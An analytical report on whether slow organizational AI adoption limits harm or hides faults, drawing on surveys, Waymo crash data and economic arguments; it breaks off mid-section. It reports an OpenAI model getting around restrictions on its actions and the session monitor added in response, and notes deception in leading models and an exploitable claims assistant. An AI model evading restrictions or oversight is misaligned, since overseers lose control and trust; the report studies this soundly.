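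AI use varied widely between units with similar work. In one editorial unit, 92% of respondents used AI, and 64% of those users rated its value as high or very high. In another, which had only 17 respondents, 59% used it, and 20% of those users (two people) rated it that highly. Moe and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in editorial content and work culture.

Employees chose their own tools, worked out their own methods and seldom discussed them, so a good method rarely spread beyond the team that found it. Interviewees said they lacked time to experiment, and the company was already in a long reorganization that took up attention. General guidelines existed, but units interpreted them differently. A pitch for a popular show included an AI-generated picture of a house that did not exist, and a manager objected that such images can leave people feeling deceived.

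Organizations did not share accounts of failures well either. One interviewee said, "We do not need more best practices. We need worst-case examples." Without a way to share such examples, two units can each discover the same fault while a third keeps using the tool, unaware of it.

One software team stalled after a visible failure. Its developers had written their own AI guidelines but still disagreed about acceptable use. One was an AI enthusiast and another a strong skeptic. Then a problem in live software turned out to involve AI-generated code. The skeptic began examining the enthusiast's work more closely, and other developers grew reluctant to review code they suspected AI had written. The enthusiast stopped promoting AI, and the team ran none of its planned trials.

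This account comes from an interviewee and concerns a single team, and the quarrel had started before the incident. But after the incident, one person checked AI-generated code more carefully and several others checked it less, so the team could have become worse at catching the next fault.

### Mission-driven organizations: daily use inside a permanent pilot

Ali, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations*, found organizations reaching the same result in a different way. Between March and May 2025 they interviewed 15 AI experts and technology leaders, 11 from environmental organizations, three from humanitarian ones and one from a development organization. Staff used chatbots and office assistants to draft reports, summarize meetings and write to donors. In their most consequential work, the organizations largely limited AI to pilots under close human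 supervision.

Ali and colleagues grouped the barriers into five kinds and counted how many interviewees raised each:

| Barrier | Interviewees, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Scattered, sensitive or unrepresentative data | 10 |
| Ethical concerns | 9 |
| Dependence on outside vendors | 9 |
| Institutional inertia | 8 |
| Too little skill and capacity to put AI into service | 7 |

Data systems were a particular problem because organizations had built many of them to satisfy individual donors, and the systems were incompatible. Salaries were too low to attract AI engineers, so people without technical training often judged which products to buy. Some pilots gave promising results but stalled in review or purchasing. Others never expanded because no one could maintain them, or because staff kept running the manual process alongside them. That duplication wastes effort, but it gives staff an independent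 answer to compare with the AI system's output.

The interviewees led technology work, so they could describe purchasing better than the mistakes a field worker found in a draft. Staff could run into many errors in their daily use of chatbots, and the official pilots would not record them.

### Distrust before use and after it

Distrust appears in both case studies, but it isn't always based on experience with AI. A handler who refuses the assistant on the first day and one who gives it up after finding a missing document may both appear in a survey under "employee attitudes", though only the second has learned something from using it.

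Workers can be reluctant to use AI well before they try it. Snyder and Hreha, writing for the Wharton School, cite a Slack survey in which 48% of desk workers said they would be uncomfortable telling a manager they had used AI for common tasks. The top reasons were that it felt like cheating and that they feared seeming incompetent or lazy. These workers may trust the output, but they are unlikely to report its errors, since doing so would reveal that they had used it.

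Other people distrust AI because they have seen earlier technology projects fail. Some of the leaders whom Ali and colleagues interviewed recalled digital projects that had failed through poor oversight and excessive ambition. The paper cites Uganda, where a 2018 audit found that failures in biometric and digital identity systems had inflated refugee counts, and donors suspended funding. Such cases are good evidence about how institutions introduce technology but weak evidence about language models.

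People who distrust an AI system before using it can still be right. Journalists at TV 2 worried about credibility, and language models are known to invent facts. One humanitarian leader feared that an AI system would overlook vulnerable groups. Such people are applying what others have learned, and they may prevent harm. But refusing to use a system doesn't show whether that system makes the error they fear. A TV 2 interviewee also described the opposite problem, complaining that colleagues relied on AI answers uncritically.

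### What a stall reveals about the system

Suppose 1,000 organizations run AI pilots, and 200 of the systems have a serious fault. Budget and integration problems stop 400 pilots before anyone notices a fault. These problems are as likely to stop a sound system as a faulty one, so on average 80 of the 400 have faulty systems. Staff notice the fault in 40 of the remaining 120 faulty systems, and managers halt those pilots. In total, 440 pilots stall, and 120 of them have faulty systems. For an outsider who knows only that a pilot stalled, the chance that its system is faulty therefore rises from 20% to just 27%.

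The reason for a stall is far more informative than the stall itself. If managers halted the pilot because a handler found skipped documents, the fault is known, and others using the same model could look for it. If the money ran out, the chance of a fault is still 20%. The lack of money also keeps use at the level of the pilot, which leaves fewer opportunities to discover a fault. In this example, the fault was still undetected in 80 of the 120 faulty systems that stalled.

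Even when someone notices a failure, the model may not be the cause. A skipped document could result from a poor scan, and a leak of customer data from wrong access settings. Finding the cause requires records. Sinch, which sells customer-messaging services, surveyed organizations that had put AI customer service agents into production, and 74% had shut down or rolled back at least one. In Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), nearly one in five leaders in the Asia-Pacific region gave the lack of an audit trail, a record of what the agent had done, as a reason. Without an audit trail, an organization may know that something went wrong but cannot establish what, or show that it has fixed the problem.

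### How many stalls follow a failure someone saw

The reasons respondents gave allow a rough estimate, though no survey sorts stalls this way. For each set of answers, the table shows the largest share that could reflect a failure someone saw.

| Source | What respondents explained | Share that could reflect a seen failure |
|---|---|---|
| McElheran and colleagues | Barriers to AI use in US factories, 2021 | At most 9% |
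| Ali and colleagues | Barriers in mission-driven organizations, 2025 | At most 21% |
| Sinch | Rollbacks of live customer service agents, 2026 | About 72% |

In the factories, 43% of managers pointed to cost, 28% to the difficulty of finding a use for AI, 12% to a lack of expertise and 9% to employee attitudes. Only employee attitudes could include a response to AI's errors, and some of those attitudes surely formed before any use. In the interviews, ethical concerns made up 21% of the 43 mentions of a barrier. That figure also overstates the response to errors, because many of the concerns were about matters such as energy use.

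The Sinch figure is the share of all rollbacks attributed to data leaks (31% of organizations) and invented answers (22%). It greatly overstates the role of failures because Sinch asked only about rollbacks due to a "governance failure", which excluded those made because the money had run out. It also covers only systems that had already left the pilot stage. According to TechRadar, Sinch sees rollbacks as a sign of strong governance, which is plausible if organizations with better monitoring find more faults. For live systems, a fairer comparison is between the 53% of organizations in Sinch's survey that had rolled back an agent over leaks or invented answers and the nearly half of leaders in KPMG's poll who had scaled back agents over cost. The samples differ, but the two causes look about equally common after launch.

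A reasonable estimate is that 10 to 25% of stalls in AI pilots follow a failure someone saw. The rest come from cost, integration, unclear purpose, slow approval or distrust that formed before use. The upper figure is slightly higher than the interviews support because answers that give other reasons can hide errors. Gartner found that projects failed most often when managers expected AI to do more than it could reliably deliver in complex IT operations, and participants in the study by Challapally and colleagues ranked output quality second among the obstacles to scaling.

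The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The factory survey covered what kept plants from using AI rather than why pilots stopped growing, and surveys of abandoned projects mix cancellations with stalls. Most of the answers came from executives and technology leaders, who may never have heard about the errors. Young observes that analysts, consultants and the trade press all blame organizational factors instead of the models, but many of them sell help with those factors.

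The reason managers record for ending an AI project can also hide a fault in the tool. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* lists poor data, weak risk controls, rising costs and unclear business value as the reasons organizations abandoned projects after a trial. If the insurer's handlers reread every document because the summaries are sometimes incomplete, the assistant saves them no time. The claims director would then see no measurable benefit and might record unclear business value as the reason.

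## The view that slow adoption is a safety buffer

Managers who stall a pilot over money, data or approval are seldom thinking about safety, but on one view the delay still protects people. The insurer's assistant does far less harm to claimants when 50 handlers use it than it would if all 2,000 did, whatever the reason for the delay.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case that slow adoption is a protection in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet, which transformed economies over decades. They write about whole economies and do not discuss stalled pilots, so applying their argument to the insurer extends it.

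### The argument and its evidence

Evidence can confirm or refute some steps of the argument, while others are premises or forecasts.

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| AI does its good and its harm when people deploy it, not while a laboratory develops it. | Premise, partly testable |
| Where mistakes are costly, safety concerns, regulation and the pace of organizational change keep deployment slow. | Empirical |
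| Organizations enlarge each round of use only after the previous one has gone well. | Empirical, and also a recommendation |
| People discover faults in the small rounds, while the damage is still limited. | Empirical |
| People therefore have time to correct AI systems before those systems control anything that could cause a catastrophe. | Forecast |

The argument depends mostly on its premise about deployment. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a long causal chain between a more capable model and any effect on society, with many points where companies, regulators and users can intervene. They conclude that how people deploy models matters more than how fast the models improve, and they apply this even to AI that improves itself. At the insurer, a model that skips documents harms no claimant until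 a handler relies on it. The premise is harder to apply to AI developers, because they deploy their newest models in their own research.

The evidence for slow deployment is strongest where mistakes can do serious harm. For an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most of the tools in use relied on decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked inputs, and none used transformers, the design behind current chatbots. The essay attributes this mainly to safety, since developers of complex models struggle to foresee all the conditions in which people will use them, as happened with Epic's sepsis tool. Regulation adds further limits, such as US oversight of medical devices and the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

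Adoption can also be slow for reasons other than safety. Factories had access to electric power for nearly 40 years before it showed up clearly in productivity figures, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings around production lines and give workers more autonomy.

The idea that use grows in rounds comes from a comparison with games. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, surpassed every human at chess after only a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows driving in more realistic conditions, which yields better data for the next version. This loop took more than two decades because each round put people on real roads at risk, so companies could expand it only a little at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most consequential uses of AI to resemble driving. Much of what organizations know is also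 unwritten, so some will have to go through their own rounds instead of copying someone else's results.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to misaligned behavior. If a robot took an order to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible so literally that it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. This reasoning is weaker for a system that behaves well in every small trial and badly once it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem. They want developers to examine a model's internal workings, monitor it in use, restrict what it can reach, and add automatic shut-offs like the trading halts that followed the Flash Crash of 2010. Their confidence here depends on how well these methods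 will work, which the history of slow adoption cannot establish.

### Self-driving cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is the clearest example of expansion in rounds. It adds a few cities at a time and admits riders gradually in each. In September 2026 it began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, after tens of thousands of people had signed up. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, puts the new total at 14 cities. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas and notes that Waymo does not disclose exact fleet sizes.

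Regulators have better information than the public does about most AI systems. California requires robotaxi operators to regularly file data on their service, and a 2021 federal order required them to report crashes to the US road safety agency. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the state's figures to show that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. Its cars had no passenger for nearly half of their miles. Those empty miles provide no evidence about the danger to riders, but they count fully as evidence about the danger to pedestrians and other drivers.

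Operators track how many miles their driverless cars travel, so outsiders can compare the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, examined roughly 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

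Waymo's own count covers 271 million miles. The company says its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Loupia (*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026) adds that the gap was wider for pedestrians and cyclists, but cautions that the result depends on the method.

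The independent result also has limits. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, notes that crash data on autonomous vehicles is much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception to the good record. Expanding city by city makes a local problem easier to notice, because it appears in that city's figures instead of being hidden in a national average.

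Waymo's rounds of expansion are now growing quickly. In one week of October 2026 it announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It had roughly 4,000 cars that month and reportedly aims for 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). On the buffer view, adoption should go this way, because the larger rounds follow a long and mostly good record.

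Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the market for self-driving cars rewarded caution. Waymo expanded conservatively and leads the industry. Its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its license and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Four companies, counting Tesla, are too few to establish the cause, and it is easy to call a firm's culture lax after it has failed. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks. Cruise later admitted that it had left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators. The limit on unsafe deployment worked despite the incomplete report because an injury on a public street was hard to hide and the state had the power to take the cars off the road.

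A claims assistant's failures produce nothing as obvious as an injured pedestrian. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar contrast with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms recommendation algorithms caused and regulators have been slow to act.

### McDonald's and the automated drive-through

McDonald's limited a much less dangerous system in a similar way. In 2021 it was testing automated order-taking at ten drive-throughs in Chicago. Its chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, said the system was about 85% accurate and that employees had to step in on about a fifth of orders. IBM took over the unit that developed the technology later that year, and the test grew to more than 100 restaurants, still less than 1% of the roughly 13,500 in the US. In June 2024 Restaurant Business reported that McDonald's had told franchisees in a memo that it was ending the test and would switch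 the system off by July 26.

Customers could see the errors. In one widely shared video, the system kept adding chicken nuggets to an order while the people in the car begged it to stop. A wrong order costs a few dollars, and employees at the same restaurant could go back to taking orders. McDonald's controlled the trial and could end it everywhere on the same day.

In its memo, the company still described voice ordering as part of its restaurants' future, and it had already signed an agreement with Google Cloud in December 2023. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company planned to bring new technology, including AI-enabled drive-throughs, to its 43,000 restaurants worldwide.

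McDonald's never said publicly that wrong orders were why it ended the test. So the case is better evidence that a company can withdraw a small system cheaply than that it can learn what to fix from a small trial. For much of those three years, an outsider could not have told whether the company was testing the system or had stalled.

### Does AI spread like earlier technologies?

An electric motor that a factory bought in 1910 was the same machine in 1915, but the provider of the insurer's assistant may replace the underlying model several times during a one-year trial. What handlers learned about its errors in January may not apply in December. Earlier technologies also improved, personal computers very quickly, but a faster computer rarely made different kinds of mistakes in the same task.

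*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the essay, argues more broadly that electricity may be the wrong comparison, because earlier inventions gave people better tools for acting on their own thinking, whereas AI does some of the thinking. On this account, slow adoption is evidence about institutions and reveals little about the technology. The reply also points out that software companies already let AI write much of their code, which the essay had treated as work that still needed people.

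Narayanan and Kapoor had answered much of this in the guide. They expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because the main obstacles are laws, institutions and working habits, which a better model does not remove. Their example is US air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. This is a good answer to the claim that better models will quickly transform the economy. It does less to support the safety argument, because slow institutions limit how much AI is used but do not make last year's observations valid for this year's model.

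Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to the guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that makes AI better. In a conference talk published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" such a break occurs. He and his colleagues now plan regular tests for it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that in their first trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. They accept that AI has progressed rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to verify, so the trial measures only the open-ended part of research.

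Other critics deny that adoption was slow where it matters. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals buying a prediction tool, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Many of these people did not wait for their institutions' approval. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update. Its developer took it down briefly, and once it was restored, millions of people went on asking it factual questions. This fits poorly with the claim that organizations expand their use of AI only after earlier uses have gone well.

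Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that making a capability available to everyone doesn't mean people will use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. The guide also cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing dictation. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 12% and 76% is probably due in large part to how each survey worded its question, and neither figure measures how often doctors changed a treatment because of an answer.

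In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless concede that an old "buffer has been swept away". People who adopted the internet in the 1990s had years to learn while computers became cheaper, connections faster and websites more numerous, whereas AI companies now release a new capability to everyone at once. They think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, though it feels much faster because people must keep deciding whether to use each new tool. Vinsel (2026) goes further in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk to a meeting of historians, and says generative AI is being adopted in "the most normal way imaginable". But the loss of gradual release matters for safety even if average use stays low, because a faulty update can now reach every user on the day a company releases it.

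Organizations are also giving AI a role in consequential decisions before it has been proven over a long period. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites the US armed forces' wide use of AI and the Pentagon's request to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes". Narayanan and Kapoor excluded military AI from their essay because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. That is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but it leaves out some of the decisions in which an undetected fault could kill people. The critics also doubt that market pressure will restrain careless developers, since competing companies may accept errors to move faster.

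The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes disagreement among experts about whether adoption will continue to trail capability. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, identifies two reasons the lag might shrink. AI may become flexible enough to fit into existing jobs without organizations having to redesign the work, and bold early adopters may outcompete cautious ones and force them to follow. The analysis reduces the view to a prediction that AI will not suddenly become so general and capable that past technologies stop being a guide, and a choice by people to keep humans in control even when removing them would be profitable. Evidence can bear on the prediction, but slow adoption so far does not guarantee that companies will keep choosing human control.

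### What the view has to assume

An organization learns from slow adoption only if people use the time to look for faults. Waymo's miles count as evidence because the company records them and outsiders can compare its crashes with those of human drivers. The insurer's pilot could also provide evidence if somebody checked the assistant's work for skipped documents. If nobody does, the pilot still limits the harm, which benefits the claimants outside it. But the insurer has no more reason to trust the assistant after twelve months than after one, and a manager who mistakes the quiet year for a successful test may approve a much larger pilot.

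The view also assumes that organizations can stop using an AI system. Today the insurer could withdraw the assistant in a day, because 1,950 handlers still work the old way and the other 50 remember how. Withdrawal would be harder once new handlers had trained only with the assistant, or once other software depended on its summaries. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend designing systems so that people can reverse what the systems do, but some actions cannot be reversed. The insurer can reopen an underpaid claim and pay the difference, but if the assistant sends a claimant's medical records to a stranger, ending the pilot will not get them back.

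## The view that slow adoption is a blind spot

The insurer's pilot has gone a year without a reported problem. The assistant may work well, or it may be skipping documents without the claims director knowing. People who regard slow adoption as a blind spot worry about the second possibility, because an organization may later rely on a system whose faults it never found.

The view that slow adoption is a blind spot often combines two different ideas. One is that slow adoption leads to too little use for failures to appear. If the assistant makes mistakes only on claims from large storms, 50 handlers in a calm year may never see one. The other is that much of the use goes unrecorded. The 50 handlers may notice skipped documents every week and correct the mistakes without reporting them, while some of the other 1,950 paste claims into chatbots that the company has not approved.

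The two problems also need different remedies. More use would expose the storm problem sooner, but it would only add to the silent corrections. Better records would reveal those corrections, but they can't show problems that appear only in a storm that hasn't happened yet. AI companies, economists and safety researchers have each argued part of this case, mostly without stalled pilots in mind.

### Releasing early and in stages

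The view that slow adoption is a blind spot starts from the limits of testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones. It also cites a medical study in which models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. If some failures appear only in real use, it is better to find them while few people depend on the system. Developers should therefore release a system early to a small group, watch it, fix what goes wrong and then widen access.

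OpenAI calls this iterative deployment, and the blogger thezvi quotes its explanation in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. OpenAI once imagined that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden jump, and it withheld its early model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, with experience of each helping to make the next one safe.

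OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives a recent example. The company had allowed limited, monitored internal use of a model that works on its own for very long periods. The model sometimes got around restrictions on what it could do, which OpenAI's existing tests had not predicted. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

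The episode is good evidence that use can reveal what tests miss, but much weaker evidence that organizations should use AI more, because limited use was enough to reveal the problem. Someone who sees slow adoption as a buffer could cite it too. OpenAI's trial was small, like the insurer's, but OpenAI had a monitoring system and people ready to act on what it found.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in wider use, since it sells access to its models. Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) argues that innovation is outpacing adoption and that countries must make better use of what AI can already do. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that the extra use would primarily benefit OpenAI, a point the company's report does not address. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), however, the company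 and two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The two positions are compatible, but a cap on future models would probably reduce OpenAI's current sales less than slower adoption would.

That interest matters most when a company decides whether a limited release has gone well enough to widen. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue that developers left to themselves will not do the amount of testing that is best for society, because some of the harm falls on other people. They also assume that developers are more optimistic about the risks than everyone else. They propose that a regulator decide whether a system needs a limited trial, then use the results to approve wide release or withdraw the system. Financial regulators already run such trials, called regulatory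 sandboxes. Britain introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have followed.

A sandbox trial is meant to inform a decision. The insurer has a limited trial but has never made the decision, so its pilot no longer works as a careful first stage, even if it began as one.

### Harms that only use can reveal

Economists disagree about whether people learn anything by waiting to adopt a technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a society that learns about a technology's risks over time and conclude that adoption should be gradual. This is learning by waiting, in which research or other people's experience reveals harms regardless of how much one uses the technology.

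Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much depends on that assumption. If harms instead come to light only through real deployment, delay brings no information and postpones the benefits. If society can also withdraw the technology once harm appears, quick adoption can make sense even for someone who expects somewhat more harm than good, because use would stop if the results were bad but continue for years if they were good.

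Gans thinks some harms can be found without learning by use. Drug trials and building codes work because the conditions studied resemble those in actual use. That resemblance is harder to achieve when people change their behavior in response to AI. In schools, for example, generative AI might make assessment harder and discourage students at first, but give them new and more personal ways to learn in the longer term. A short trial could find the early harms but end before the benefits appeared.

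A claims assistant could have the opposite problem. Repair shops might discover that certain phrases in an estimate lead the assistant to propose higher payments. Few shops would notice or exploit this while only one handler in 40 used the assistant. Once every handler used it, the phrases could spread quickly among shops, and even careful reading during the pilot would not have revealed the problem.

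Gans's argument has a weak point when applied to organizations like the insurer. In his framework, the more widely people adopt a harmful technology, the more likely the regulator is to learn of the harm, and at full adoption the regulator is certain to learn of it. A period without bad news is therefore a reason for confidence. At the insurer, bad news has to pass from handler to manager, and it doesn't when handlers correct errors without reporting them, so the claims director might hear little even in full production.

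### Use that nobody records

The claim about unrecorded use concerns that chain. Kasneci and Kasneci, who coined the term calibration debt, argue that the most consequential failure of AI may be that people lose the ability to detect, contest and correct errors. Fields such as aviation stay safe despite mistakes because they have procedures for reporting them and recovering from them. An organization that loses those procedures can suffer serious harm from a system with a modest error rate.

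Their argument includes a selection effect that applies well to pilots. Organizations rarely adopt an obviously broken system at scale, so the surviving systems are those that seem competent. If the insurer's assistant had written nonsense, the pilot would have ended in its first week. Its remaining faults are likely to resemble ordinary work, such as a fluent summary that leaves out one document.

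Kasneci and Kasneci also describe "fictional human oversight", in which a person formally reviews the output but lacks the time, evidence or authority to judge it. If the handlers accept 98 of every 100 proposed payments unchanged, the claims director can't tell from that figure whether the assistant is very good or the handlers have stopped checking.

Kasneci and Kasneci worry that AI systems are advancing faster than people can build auditing and oversight, so their reasoning counts against a hasty rollout at least as much as against a neglected pilot. Their paper does not argue against slow adoption, and it gives no estimate of how often organizations lose the ability to correct errors.

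Governments have a similar difficulty on a larger scale. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, writes about robots and other machines that combine AI with a physical body. By governance lag Liu means the delay between a change in how people deploy these machines and an effective public response to it. The delay has three parts:

- Observational lag is the time before public bodies can see where the machines are working and which tasks they have taken over.
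- Institutional lag is the time that agencies, many of them organized around whole jobs and single firms, need to respond to what they see.
- Distributive lag is the time before help reaches the workers and regions that lose out.

Observational lag often comes first, since agencies can hardly respond to a change they can't see. Liu adds that this isn't always the case, because losses can spread even when governments observe deployment well.

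Robot statistics illustrate the problem. In 2024, factories worldwide had 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees. That figure does not show which robots run on general AI models or how the robots changed people's work. In a warehouse, robots might take over moving goods while staff keep picking and packing, and employment figures would not change. Surveys that count each firm using AI once also don't show how the firm uses it or how work there has changed.

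Liu is mainly concerned with effects on work, not with AI systems that misbehave, and concedes that direct data on robots with general AI models are scarce. But Liu's proposal would also help find faults. Large users would regularly report the model version, site, tasks affected and hours of operation, and Liu's warehouse example adds safety incidents. An agency could use the hours and incidents to calculate a failure rate, much as outsiders do with Waymo's miles and crashes.

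No company can assemble such a picture alone. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that the signs of an AI failure may be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the developers who build products on a model. Within a single organization, unapproved tools hide more of them.

### Abandoned pilots and repeated failures

Organizations that abandon a pilot usually keep what they learned to themselves. They have little reason to publicize a disappointing trial, and customers who never encountered the system have nothing to complain about. A cancelled project, like a stalled one, can therefore leave a gap in what everyone else knows.

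Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, looked for abandoned systems in a public repository of AI incidents and controversies with 2,109 entries, and also surveyed 28 practitioners. They found 91 cases in the repository. Organizations had dropped 85% of these systems after deployment and only 5% at the pilot stage. The practitioners described 12 abandoned projects, nine of which had ended while teams were still defining the problem, collecting data or evaluating the model. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of the 91 public cases, while the practitioners most often cited difficulties in development as the reason.

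Twelve projects are too few to show how common early abandonment is, and many of them may have had no dangerous fault. The repository depends on public reports, which are mostly about deployed systems that upset someone, so it would miss quiet pilots however many there were.

Widely available AI tools leave more public evidence of harm than internal pilots do. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) used language models to sort social media comments about AI into types of harm, supplementing the categories that experts draw up in advance. An insurer's internal pilot generates few such comments, since claims handlers can't post their customers' claims online.

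Because of this silence, several organizations can meet the same failure without knowing it. Suppose 20 insurers each pilot the same assistant with 50 handlers, and a fault in it does harm about 22 times a year at each insurer. If handlers catch one case in ten, each insurer knows of about two and may blame them on bad scans. Together the insurers know of about 44, which would suggest a fault in the assistant, but nobody has a record of all 44.

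Other high-risk industries collect near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, to catch such patterns early. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. People who keep records of AI incidents haven't settled whether the same fault in 20 deployments counts as one incident or 20.

### More use also means more harm

If the insurer extended its assistant from 50 handlers to 200, it could expect about 88 harmful cases a year instead of 22. Defenders of early release reply that the benefits may outweigh the added harm, depending on how bad the harm is and whether anyone can undo it.

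If a typical case is a $500 underpayment, the 66 extra cases cost claimants $33,000 until the insurer finds the fault and pays them back. That is a modest price for catching the fault before full production. If a typical case is a leaked medical file, the insurer would do better to test the assistant on closed claims, where a mistake affects no one.

Gans reaches a similar conclusion about society as a whole. When adoption is hard to reverse, even an optimist has reason to hold back at first, since early enthusiasm could lock in a harm. A pessimist may still have reason to allow a little use to learn from it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, adds that reliable laboratory methods are more valuable when adoption is irreversible. His column *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommends small-scale experiments that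 find harms while it is still possible to limit the damage. A well-run pilot would fit that description better than a rush into production.

Spending money to limit harm can also reduce how much an organization needs to learn through trials. If the insurer had a second person check every payment above $10,000, it would have less need to try out the assistant to discover its errors on large claims.

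Adoption also tends to become harder to reverse as use grows. Liu cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to shape before its effects are known and hardest to change once they are (the name comes from David Collingridge, who described it in a 1980 book). The case for learning by use is therefore strongest for small rounds that somebody is watching.

The objection is weak against better record-keeping. If 50 handlers write down the skipped documents they already notice, no additional claimants are exposed to the assistant. This takes handlers' time, and fuller logs can threaten privacy, but those drawbacks differ in kind from the harm that wider use brings.

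### What would count against the view

The claim that too little use hides failures would be weaker if wide use seldom revealed new kinds of failure. Researchers could test this across many systems by comparing the faults that organizations found in pilots with those that appeared in the first year of production. If the lists mostly matched, small trials would be enough. OpenAI's experience is mixed evidence, since its tests missed some failures but limited use then revealed them.

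For unrecorded use, Kasneci and Kasneci suggest measuring the average time an organization takes to detect and recover from an error, how often staff report near misses, and what share of seriously wrong outputs somebody corrects before anyone acts on them. If stalled organizations did as well on these measures as organizations in full production, slow adoption would not be keeping them from noticing failures. Near-miss reports are hard to interpret, though, because a low number can mean few near misses or few people reporting them.

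Planted errors would give a clearer answer. The insurer could slip 100 summaries with a missing document into the handlers' work in the first month and another 100 in the twelfth, under supervision so that no claimant is harmed. If handlers caught 80 both times, the long trial would not have dulled their attention. A fall from 80 to 30 would be strong evidence for the blind-spot view, at least at that insurer. Kasneci and Kasneci leave it to future work to test whether their indicators improve detection in practice.

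The argument about repeated failures would weaken if vendors reliably learned of a fault from one customer and fixed it for the rest. This is plausible for a fault in a shared model, which the provider can correct for everyone at once, but less so for a fault in how each organization connected the model to its own files. Either kind of fault could cause the AI to skip a document.

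## The view that failures appear first where adoption is fast

The insurer could run its pilot for another year, or extend it to all 2,000 handlers, and still learn little about the failures that worry AI researchers most. Its assistant can't change software, contact strangers or work unattended overnight. A system can get around a restriction or hide what it has done only if it has a capable model and some freedom to act, and few stalled organizations provide both.

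A third view is that people looking for serious failures should watch the fastest adopters, because they use the strongest models first. These adopters are the companies that build the models, the institutes that test them and software developers. If failures appear first among them, a survey in which most companies are stuck in pilots is weak evidence about the danger. The evidence for this view comes mostly from incident records, so its strength depends on who noticed each failure and how.

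### Where the strongest models work first

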